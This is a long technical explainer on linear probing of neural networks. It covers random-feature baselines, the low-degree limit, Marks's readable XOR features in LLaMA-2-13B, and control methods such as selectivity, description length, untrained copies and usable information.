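Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, showed how well random features work for language. They started with GloVe word embeddings (300 numbers per word, learned from text) and combined the embeddings of each sentence's words with three kinds of random encoder:

- A random projection multiplies each embedding by a fixed random matrix, then pools the results, for example by averaging them or taking the largest value of each entry.
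- A random LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its state it keeps. It processes the sentence in both directions, and the encoder pools the resulting states.
- An echo state network also runs in both directions, with pooling at the end.

Each encoder turned a sentence into 4,096 numbers, and Wieting and Kiela trained only a logistic regression on those numbers. They tested the encoders on ten tasks, including sentiment, question type, paraphrase and similarity of meaning. For comparison, they trained InferSent, an LSTM encoder that learns from human-labeled sentence pairs, on the same word embeddings. InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points.

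This comparison uses the best random encoder for each task, which slightly favors the random side. InferSent's originally published scores, obtained with nonstandard handling of padding, are about two points ahead on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoders, but it used older word embeddings.

The random encoders took pretrained word embeddings as input. Pooling these embeddings with no encoder gave an average score of 79.9 over the ten tasks (counting correlations as percentages), compared with 82.9 for the best random encoders and 84.5 for InferSent. Most of the information the classifiers used therefore came from training the embeddings on text, and the random encoders made it easier to read out. The experiment does not show how well a network would do if its embeddings were random too.

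Wieting and Kiela also used probes to find out which properties of a sentence each encoding contained. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Property | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Swap of two adjacent words | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
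| Swap of two clauses | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Replacement of a noun or verb | 49.5 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

The last three tasks each have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. Random encoders matched the trained ones on properties that depend mostly on which words are present. The random projection did no better than chance at detecting swapped words, because pooling discards word order. The echo state network preserved some of the order and beat InferSent on that task. The trained encoders were slightly better at detecting an out-of-place noun or verb, which requires some information about which words fit together.

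Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's theorem as the idea behind their encoders, and other researchers often use it to explain why random layers help. *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective*, by Coil and Cheney, tested this explanation on image classifiers. They trained some networks in full and others with certain layers frozen at their random starting values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the widest networks with frozen layers fitted the training images slightly worse than fully trained networks (87.6% against 88.6%) but did better on new images (46.4% against 43.6%). Better separation of the training data can't explain this gain. Coil and Cheney concluded that Cover's theorem is at most a partial explanation, and suggested that freezing layers may limit overfitting.

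### The low-degree limit

Random features have a limit, which depends on how complicated the target is as a function of the input. This complexity can be measured by polynomial degree. A weighted sum of the input's entries has degree 1, a product of two entries has degree 2, and so on. The score that separated XOR in the square example had degree 2 because it included the product x1x2.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. They proved that if the number of random features is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), a readout does about as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, even with unlimited training data. Fitting polynomials of a given degree therefore takes many more features than these thresholds:

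| Degree | Threshold for d = 100 | Threshold for d = 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 26 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 134 billion |

The numbers grow so fast because there are so many polynomials to cover. With 100 inputs there are 5,050 different products of two entries, counting squares. A readout can only combine the features it has, and random features are no more likely to align with the product that matters than with any other.

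In a simulation, Ghorbani and colleagues used a simple quadratic target, the sum of the squares of the first half of the input's d entries minus the sum of the squares of the second half. Readouts of random features did no better on new inputs than always predicting the same constant. A network with around d hidden units can approximate this target well if its weights suit it, for example if each hidden unit depends on a single entry.

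More features do not remove the limit if data are scarce. Ghorbani and colleagues studied kernels that depend only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angle between them, such as the Gaussian kernel. They proved that with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) training examples, where d is the number of input dimensions, these kernels can learn only polynomials up to degree ℓ. With 100 dimensions and a few thousand examples, even a model with infinitely many random features would learn little more than the linear part of the target.

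This is compatible with Rahimi and Recht's guarantee, because the constant C can be very large for complicated targets. Yehudai and Shamir give an extreme case, where the target is a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), with large weights w and Gaussian inputs. For random features to approximate it with a mean squared error of 1/50, either the number of features or the size of the readout weights has to grow exponentially with d. Gradient-based training can easily learn such a neuron. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that networks can learn low-degree polynomials through random features, but the width their proof requires grows exponentially with the degree.

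These theorems assume that inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere, so that all d directions vary equally. Word embeddings and activations don't satisfy this assumption. If almost all their variation were along ten directions, the relevant d might be closer to 10 than to 5,120, and a few thousand random features could cover polynomials of degree 3. A layer's width alone therefore does not determine which functions of its input a probe could read out when the weights are random.

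### Concepts that are hard to compute

Some targets are easy to read out from a random transformer, and others are hard. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a two-layer transformer with 1,024-dimensional activations at its random starting weights, including its embeddings, and trained only the final readout. When the task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199, the readout reached 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs but 0.4% on new pairs, about as good as guessing among 199 answers. When the task was to decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced, it reached 92.3%, the same median score as a fully trained transformer of that size.

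Zhong and Andreas then trained the embeddings as well and left the layers in between random. Accuracy rose to 100% on both tasks. The trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, so that adding numbers can work like adding angles. Researchers had found the same arrangement in fully trained transformers. How hard a concept is to read from random layers therefore depends on how the input represents it. Training changed only the embeddings and the readout, so the middle layers had not learned modular addition.

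The choice of dataset also affects how hard a concept is to compute. Judging the truth of arbitrary statements may require a lot of computation. But if every statement has the form "Paris is in France", truth depends only on which two names are paired, so it is a degree-2 function of variables that record which names occur. If the trained embeddings of cities are similar to those of their countries, even a random network might make truth partly readable.

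If no simple function of the input predicts a concept on a dataset, but a linear probe reads it accurately from a trained network and not from an untrained copy, that is good evidence that the trained network computed the concept or something closely correlated with it. The probe only takes a weighted sum, and a feasible number of random features could not have supplied the rest of the computation.

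Decoding a concept that would be hard to read from random features is not evidence that the network uses the concept for the behavior being studied. Suppose a network is trained on two tasks, one of which requires it to work out whether the number of 1s among ten bits is even or odd. This property is a polynomial of degree 10 in the bits, so it would be very hard to read from random features. If the network computes it on every input, a probe will also find it during the second task, even if the output on that task does not depend on it.

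## Decodable combinations of features that a model has no reason to compute

In the parity example, at least one task required the network to compute the concept, but linear probes on language models can also find combinations of concepts that no task seems to require. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on LLaMA-2-13B that the AI researcher Sam Marks published in January 2024. He used the 3,000 true and false city statements from the earlier example of a probe with more dimensions than examples.

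### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negated versions, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input then had three binary features: has_alice, has_not and label (whether the statement is true). The table shows the first two and their XOR:

| Input | has_alice | has_not | has_alice XOR has_not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
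| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Marks recorded the layer 14 residual stream at the period that ends every statement and trained separate probes for the features and for their XORs. The XOR in the table matters most because it has no natural meaning. By contrast, has_not XOR label is 1 exactly when the city is in the named country, which a model might well compute anyway.

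If "Alice" adds one vector to the activation and "not" adds another, whatever else the input contains, the four combinations form a parallelogram. XOR is 1 at two opposite corners, and no hyperplane can separate those from the other two. A linear probe could therefore be at most 75% accurate, for example by computing OR, which differs from XOR only when both features are 1. But Marks's XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements. This was also true when the name came at the end of the input, and when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

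In another test, Marks subtracted the average activation of all negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the unnegated ones. The two groups then had the same average, so linear probes could no longer read has_not. They could still read has_alice XOR has_not accurately, though their accuracy would have fallen to 50% if the activations were simple sums. So there must have been a direction along which "Alice" moved the activation one way in unnegated statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

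XORs are not always decodable. Another researcher ran a similar test on a different model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews with the same two prefixes. Probes for the prefix and for the review's sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%, which an OR probe would also reach. The researcher called this result preliminary. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, others found that XOR probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

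Even when a network needs an XOR, probes may not be able to decode it until the layer that computes it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer that learned a rule whose output is the XOR of three neighboring bits. After the first layer, probes could partly decode the individual bits but predicted the XOR no better than chance. After the second layer, they predicted the XOR with 98.4% accuracy.

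### Where the extra direction could come from

For two features a and b, each 0 or 1, we can write the average activation as

h = h_0 + a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·u

The vectors v_a and v_b are what features a and b each add to the activations on their own, and u is an extra change that occurs only when both features are 1. If these three vectors are linearly independent, there is a linear probe whose weights w satisfy w·v_a = 1, w·v_b = 1 and w·u = −2. Its score is a + b − 2ab, the XOR of a and b, plus a constant. A probe can therefore decode the XOR whenever u is large enough compared with the other variation in the activations.

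The vector u might arise by chance, because an activation is the result of many weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and some direction in a high-dimensional space might happen to match the XOR. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each parameter of LLaMA-2-13B, which erased what the model had learned but preserved many statistical properties of its weights. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, since even a random embedding of "Alice" is the same every time the word appears. But the XOR probe did no better than 75%, the accuracy of a probe that computes OR instead. Chance alone was therefore not enough to produce u, at least in this network.

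Three other explanations depend on training, so the shuffled network does not rule them out.

One possible cause is interference between features that share parts of the network. An attention head has a fixed total of attention to distribute over the tokens. If one head carries information about both the name and the negation to the final period, "not" will take some of the attention that "Alice" would otherwise receive. The representation of "Alice" at the period will then be slightly different in negated statements, and this difference is u. If this is right, disabling the shared heads should make the XOR harder to decode.

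Alternatively, the model may compute many useful features that each correlate weakly with some combination of a and b, and the probe may add them up. For example, a feature for Michael Jordan would correlate with the AND of "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan". Marks considered this the most likely explanation but still found it surprising, because near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few with very little noise. If each feature's average differed by 0.1 standard deviations between the two values of the XOR, and the noise in different features were independent and Gaussian, a probe would need about 2,200 features to reach 99% accuracy.

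Computing XORs might also be useful in general. Rohin Shah, whose remarks prompted the experiments, pointed out that if a, b and their XOR are all linearly readable, then so is every other boolean function of a and b. An early layer can't use the results of later layers, so a network might do better by computing many combinations in advance and discarding most of them. One commenter compared this to reservoir computing.

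Marks objected that the number of combinations grows too fast. Twenty features have over a million XORs of two or more features, and a network would need some way to avoid computing most of them. Shah replied that XORs of many features are probably less useful, or weaker if they arise by accident, so the network might contain mainly the 190 XORs of two features.

These experiments do not settle which explanation is correct. They also did not include interventions on the XOR to test whether the model's output depends on it. A combination like has_true XOR has_banana has no obvious use, but the model could still use it.

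### Separable features and usable features

A perfect probe does not guarantee that the next layer can use a feature reliably. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two meanings of "linearly represented":

- A feature is weakly linearly represented, or linearly separable, if some direction r gives every input with the feature a higher score r·h than every input without it.
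- A feature is ε-linearly represented if some score r·h, plus a constant if needed, is within ε of the feature's value (0 or 1) on every input.

A single unit can compute the AND of two features of the second kind to within 2ε. If s_1 and s_2 are the scores for the two features, the unit outputs ReLU(s_1 + s_2 − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With ε = 0.1, the output is more than 0.8 when both features are 1 and less than 0.2 otherwise.

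Hänni and colleagues show what can go wrong when features are merely separable. In their example, the activations (x1, x2) fill a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. One feature is 1 when x1 is positive, and the other is 1 when x2 is positive. Both are separable, but x1 = 0.001 and x1 = −0.001 have different feature values and almost identical activations. A layer with finite weights can magnify the small difference in activations only by a limited factor, so no readout of the next layer can be close to 1 whenever both features are 1 and close to 0 everywhere else.

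Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that the AND is not separable after the next layer. Their example does not support this. The smaller of x1 and x2 is positive exactly when both features are 1, and a readout of three ReLU units can compute it as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). But this score can be arbitrarily close to zero, which leaves no margin for noise.

### A random layer that contains every AND

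The universal AND problem is to compute the AND of every pair among m binary inputs. One ReLU unit per pair would be enough, but 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 units. Hänni and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough if the inputs are sparse, meaning that at most a small fixed number of them are 1 at a time. They also proved that a single ReLU layer can do this without training. With random Gaussian weights and no biases, the layer ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND with probability close to 1, if its width is at least about 1/ε² times a factor that grows only as a power of log m.

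The proof constructs a readout for each pair of inputs, k and l. About half of the units receive weights of the same sign from k and l, and the rest receive weights of opposite signs. The readout subtracts the total output of the opposite-sign units from that of the same-sign units. If no other input is 1 and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average output per unit is:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Same-sign units | Opposite-sign units | Difference |
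|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only one input is 1, the sign of the other weight has no effect. When both are 1, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise and shrink the difference, but the readout averages over all the units, so the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the width.

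Hänni and colleagues extended the result to inputs in superposition, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Their version requires all activations to have about the same length. Since a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), the XOR is readable wherever a, b and their AND are all available with small enough errors. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's findings, and they warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence of use, even when its direction explains a large share of the variance.

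Yet Marks's shuffled network was also random, and its XOR was not readable above the 75% baseline. This may be because the theorem assumes sparse inputs whose effects are large compared with everything else that reaches the layer. In the shuffled network, information about the name could reach the final period only through random attention, which probably mixed it with information about all the other tokens. If two features each change a unit's input by a small amount δ, a smooth nonlinearity produces individual effects proportional to δ but a joint effect proportional to δ², so the XOR of weak features is much weaker than the features themselves.

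Fabien Roger ran a simpler test of whether random networks make XORs decodable by chance. Roger passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU networks in sequence, with skip connections that add each network's input to its output. Probes could read the XOR of two entries only when the inputs were very redundant, which Roger arranged by joining many copies of a shorter vector.

This fits the low-degree limit on random features. A vector with 1,000 independent entries has 499,500 products of two different entries, far too many for a layer of similar width to cover. If the vector instead consists of 50 copies of 20 entries, it has only 190 distinct products. Roger noted that transformer activations are often redundant, though perhaps not enough for this effect.

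In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal AND problem, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 hidden units. Almost every hidden weight took one of two values, apparently at random, and every unit contributed to every output, so no pair of inputs had its own units. For any two inputs, the hidden units fall into four classes, depending on which of the two values each input's weight takes. The classes respond differently enough that a readout can combine them into any boolean function of the two inputs, including XOR. When Newgas froze the hidden layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern.

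In a forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas explains how XORs of unrelated features could become readable. Suppose a network has to compute ANDs within each of two groups of features, but never across them. Spreading both tasks over the same units lets more of the errors average out. A probe could then read combinations that cross the two groups, although the network only reads combinations within each group.

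### Linear representation and linear accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, which is how a network writes a feature, from linear accessibility, which is how a decoder can read it.

A set of features z_1, …, z_m has a linear representation if the activation is the sum z_1·a_1 + … + z_m·a_m, where a_i is the representation vector of feature i. The features are linearly accessible if each one also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with the activation is within ε of z_i. A linear probe tests only whether features are linearly accessible.

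A feature's representation vector and probe vector can point in different directions. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) recovers "cat" perfectly because its dot product with the "happy" vector is zero, and (0, 1) recovers "happy". Adding (1, −1) to the activation would raise the "cat" score by 2 but also lower the "happy" score by 1. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two vectors can even be almost perpendicular if they are long enough.

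Linear decoding also requires more dimensions than nonlinear decoding. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover all of them from about k·log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding requires at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k²·log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding but nearly quadruples them for linear decoding. When feature directions are nearly perpendicular, each active feature can slightly disturb the reading of another. Limiting each disturbance to ε/k keeps the total error within ε, but this takes about k² dimensions.

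An XOR that a probe can decode need not be one of the features the network adds together to form its activations. In Marks's case, the term ab·u equals (a·u + b·u − (a XOR b)·u)/2. The same activations can therefore be written as a sum that includes the AND or as one that includes the XOR, and a probe can't show which of the two, if either, later layers use.

### Features that never vary in the training data

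Readable XORs could make probes fail on new data even when nothing visible in the training set is confounded with the label. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth, *a*, on statements that are all about geography. Let *b* be 1 for statements that are not about geography, so *b* is always 0 in training. Then *a* XOR *b* equals *a* on every training example. On a statement about history, *b* is 1 and *a* XOR *b* is the opposite of *a*, so a probe that had learned *a* XOR *b* would give the wrong answer.

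As with the two hidden units that agreed on every training example, the probe will usually learn a mixture of the two directions. Code each feature as 1 or −1, and let p and q be the distances by which a and a XOR b shift the activation along two perpendicular directions. With equal noise in every direction and plenty of data, logistic regression weights the directions in the ratio p to q. The score is then proportional to

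p²·a + q²·(a XOR b)

In training this equals (p² + q²)·a, but when b flips it becomes (p² − q²)·a. If p = q, the two parts cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. The table gives the accuracies for p = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Shift from the XOR (q) | Accuracy while b is constant | Accuracy after b flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.4 | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
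| 2 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

A truth probe that Marks trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" still worked on those beginning with "Bob:", so truth XOR has_alice can't have been as prominent as truth itself. Probes transferred much worse from unnegated to negated statements about which country a city is in. For these statements, the XOR of truth and negation is whether the city is in the named country, which the model has good reason to compute.

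Including both values of b in the training data removes the problem for that feature. But a researcher would have to do the same for every feature the model makes readable, including ones nobody has thought of. Shah regarded the problem as an ordinary spurious correlation, since a and a XOR b are perfectly correlated in training. Marks accepted this description but argued that the problem is harder to fix than an ordinary spurious correlation, because there may be too many boolean combinations to balance.

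Combinations of simple features can also make a probe look more sophisticated than it is. For example, a film review might be followed by a claim that the review is positive or negative, and the probe has to predict whether the claim is correct. If "great" appears mostly in positive reviews, then it is a good sign that the claim is wrong when the XOR of "the review contains 'great'" and "the claim is 'positive'" is true. A probe could therefore predict correctness accurately from a small model that only detects words.

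### Why the failure is usually milder

Linear probes often generalize to somewhat different data, so XORs can't usually be as salient as the features they combine. Salience is how much the activations vary along a direction. In Marks's data, has_not lay along the direction of greatest variance and has_alice along the third greatest, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth direction onward.

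Shah argued that this difference needs no special mechanism. Basic features help more with prediction, so training would devote more of the network's weights to them, while accidental combinations would be weak. Newgas adds that an XOR can be harder to read out even when it is accessible. In the trained toy network, reading out an XOR took weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading out a single input. Probes usually penalize large weights, so they would favor the single input.

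Controlled experiments support the claim that simple features take up more of the variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs, a copy of one input and the XOR of four others. The network was perfectly accurate on both in held-out tests. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an experiment of this kind, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, compared with about 5% for the hard one.

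The order of learning explained part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the XOR first, the gap narrowed, but the simple feature still dominated. A network can also encode the components of an XOR in several ways, so the variance associated with the XOR may be spread over several directions. The bias toward simple features appeared in several types of network, but some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed it.

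Low salience therefore makes XORs less of a problem for a probe aimed at a basic feature, but a network can still use them. In these experiments, one of the network's two outputs required the XOR, yet the XOR accounted for only a small share of the variance.

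## Controls for what the probe and the input contribute

A probe's held-out accuracy can come from the network's training, from the input or from the probe's own capacity to learn. Researchers use four main controls to separate these sources. They developed most of them between 2018 and 2021 on models such as ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its word embeddings, and BERT, an early transformer. The probe scores from that work are now mostly of historical interest, but the procedures apply to any network.

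### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech might succeed by memorizing that "walk" is a verb and "dog" is a noun. The activations would only have to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorize in this way. Their procedure for English has four steps:

1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in use, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags.
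2. Relabel the text so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can learn these random labels because the same words recur in the held-out sentences, just as it could learn a coin toss shared by all paraphrases of a statement. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 sentences:

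| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags but differed greatly in how much they could memorize. Dropout, the most popular way of regularizing probes at the time, did not reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective.

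Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which also helps the probe predict real tags.

High control accuracy shows that a probe could have memorized a word list, but not that it did so on the real task. Control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a similar control task with three probing methods, and control accuracy fell substantially for all three when a random model replaced the trained one. High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds either. A probe for nouns that actually relies on word frequency will still do badly on random tags, so its selectivity will be high.

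### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe performs, but not how much data it needed or how complex it had to be. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train identical probes on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total length is

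L = t_1·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_(t_i+1), …, y_(t_(i+1)) | x_(t_i+1), …, x_(t_(i+1))), for i from 1 to S − 1

Here K is the number of possible labels, S is the number of blocks and t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i. The activations are x, the labels are y, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Suppose eight binary labels are encoded in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If a probe trained on two examples can only guess, the second block takes 2 more. If a probe trained on four examples then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the last block takes about 0.6 bits. The total is about 4.6 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. The labels would still take 8 bits if the probe needed all eight examples to find the pattern.

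Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large nonlinear probe and the same kind of random tags. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
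| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on its context, which the embedding lacks. But the random tags took far more bits to encode because the probe had to learn them word by word. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

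A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. It also removed units the probe did not need. On the word embeddings, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random tags.

Description length penalizes memorization without requiring the researcher to find a selective probe first, but it does not identify what makes the labels easy to predict. A confound that is easy to decode also gives a short code, and so may an input pattern that the architecture preserves without training.

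### Untrained copies of the network

To measure what training contributed, a researcher can probe a copy of the network whose weights still have their random starting values. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders came close to trained ones, but they received trained word embeddings. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomized the embeddings too. They compared untrained and trained LSTMs on part-of-speech tagging with different amounts of training data for the probe:

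| Method | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained language model | 97.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Untrained network | 93.8% | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

When the probe gets all the data, training the network seems to add only about three points. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than a list of each word's most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman thought that a probe with plenty of data could memorize which combinations of neighboring words go with which tags. In support of this, they found that probes could identify neighboring words more accurately from untrained networks than from any trained one. A small gap between trained and untrained networks may therefore only mean that the probe had enough data to memorize.

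The design of the untrained network also affects probe accuracy. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested whether probes could detect a replaced noun or verb in a sentence. An untrained LSTM with trained word embeddings reached 73.3% accuracy when the encoding took the largest value of each entry across the sentence. When trained on one of seven tasks, the same architecture reached 73.2–73.6% for six of the tasks and 62.1% for the other. But the untrained network reached 51.1%, close to chance, when the encoding used only the last state.

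Probes on multilingual BERT, a transformer trained on 104 languages, are much more accurate when the model is trained than when its weights are random. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the tense of a verb or the case of a noun. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the trained model, 73.5% with trained embeddings and random layers, and 67.0% with everything random. Always choosing the most common label gave 41.0%. Each probe had only 2,000 training examples, and no target word appeared in both the training and the test set. This limited how much memorization could help the probes, which may partly explain the large gap.

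A probe on the trained embedding layer alone reached about 80%, but only 73.5% with random layers on top. The random layers had made the information harder to read, so an untrained copy can be too weak a baseline. A fair comparison also includes the embedding layer.

Even if a concept is readable only after training, training may have made it readable by accident. Probes could not read Marks's XOR of "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B, so it passed this control, but the experiments did not show that the model used it.

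### Baselines on the raw input

A classifier given only the input shows how much of a probe's score can be reached without the network. Conneau and colleagues tried this for the tense of a sentence's main verb. A classifier using weighted word counts reached 77.7%, and one using averaged word embeddings reached 89.1%, close to the 90.5% of an encoder trained to translate English into German. No form of a target verb appeared in both training and test data, so the classifiers could not have memorized the target verbs' tenses. But verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the majority tense.

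A network trained from scratch on the probing task is a more demanding baseline. Acs and colleagues trained a small character-level LSTM on each task's 2,000 training examples. It averaged 85.0% accuracy, within six points of the probes on multilingual BERT. Much of what those probes decoded could therefore be learned from spelling and a few thousand labels.

Subtracting a baseline's score can be misleading if the network and the baseline hold different parts of the information. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. A probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the word embedding, although the layer contains exactly what the embedding lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the baseline to both probes:

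gain = score(baseline and activation) − score(baseline and zeros)

In conditional probing, the activation has to supply only what the baseline lacks. Information about parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between ELMo's first and second layers when measured by plain subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits with conditional probing. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word embeddings already provided.

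An input baseline rules out only the confounds it can capture. A baseline that uses word counts, for example, can't rule out a confound that depends on word order.

### Can a network add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea that probes reveal how much linguistic information a network has. They measured information as mutual information, I(T; R), which is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about the label T for an ideal decoder. Their argument has three steps:

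1. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone. By the data processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does.
2. Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so an ideal decoder could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore can't contain less information than the sentence.
3. The two amounts are equal, whatever the network has learned.

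The same would be true of an untrained copy if it also gave every sentence different activations. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the preference for simple probes. Any probe's average loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, so the best estimate comes from the best probe, however complex. On this view, finding linguistic structure with a probe is no different from the probe learning the task. They criticized control tasks for penalizing memorization, which is part of knowing a language, and pointed out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task.

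They then compared multilingual BERT with fastText word embeddings, which ignore context, choosing the best of 50 nonlinear probes each time. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, and in English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12% of the total.

Some of the estimated gains were negative, such as −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative estimates to limited training data. Even their strongest probes therefore measured how easily they could extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues ended the paper by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

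### Information that a limited decoder can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) supplied such a definition. It uses the example of encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The theory therefore measures information relative to a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes:

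H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | r) that any decoder f in V can achieve

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that do not see R. If V contains every possible decoder, I_V equals the mutual information between R and Y. With a smaller family of decoders, processing R can increase I_V.

For example, let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin tosses. The pair (x1, x2) has 1 bit of mutual information with their XOR. But the best logistic regression on the pair gives every case a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If a layer adds the product x1x2, a linear probe can predict the XOR with a loss as close to zero as we like, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

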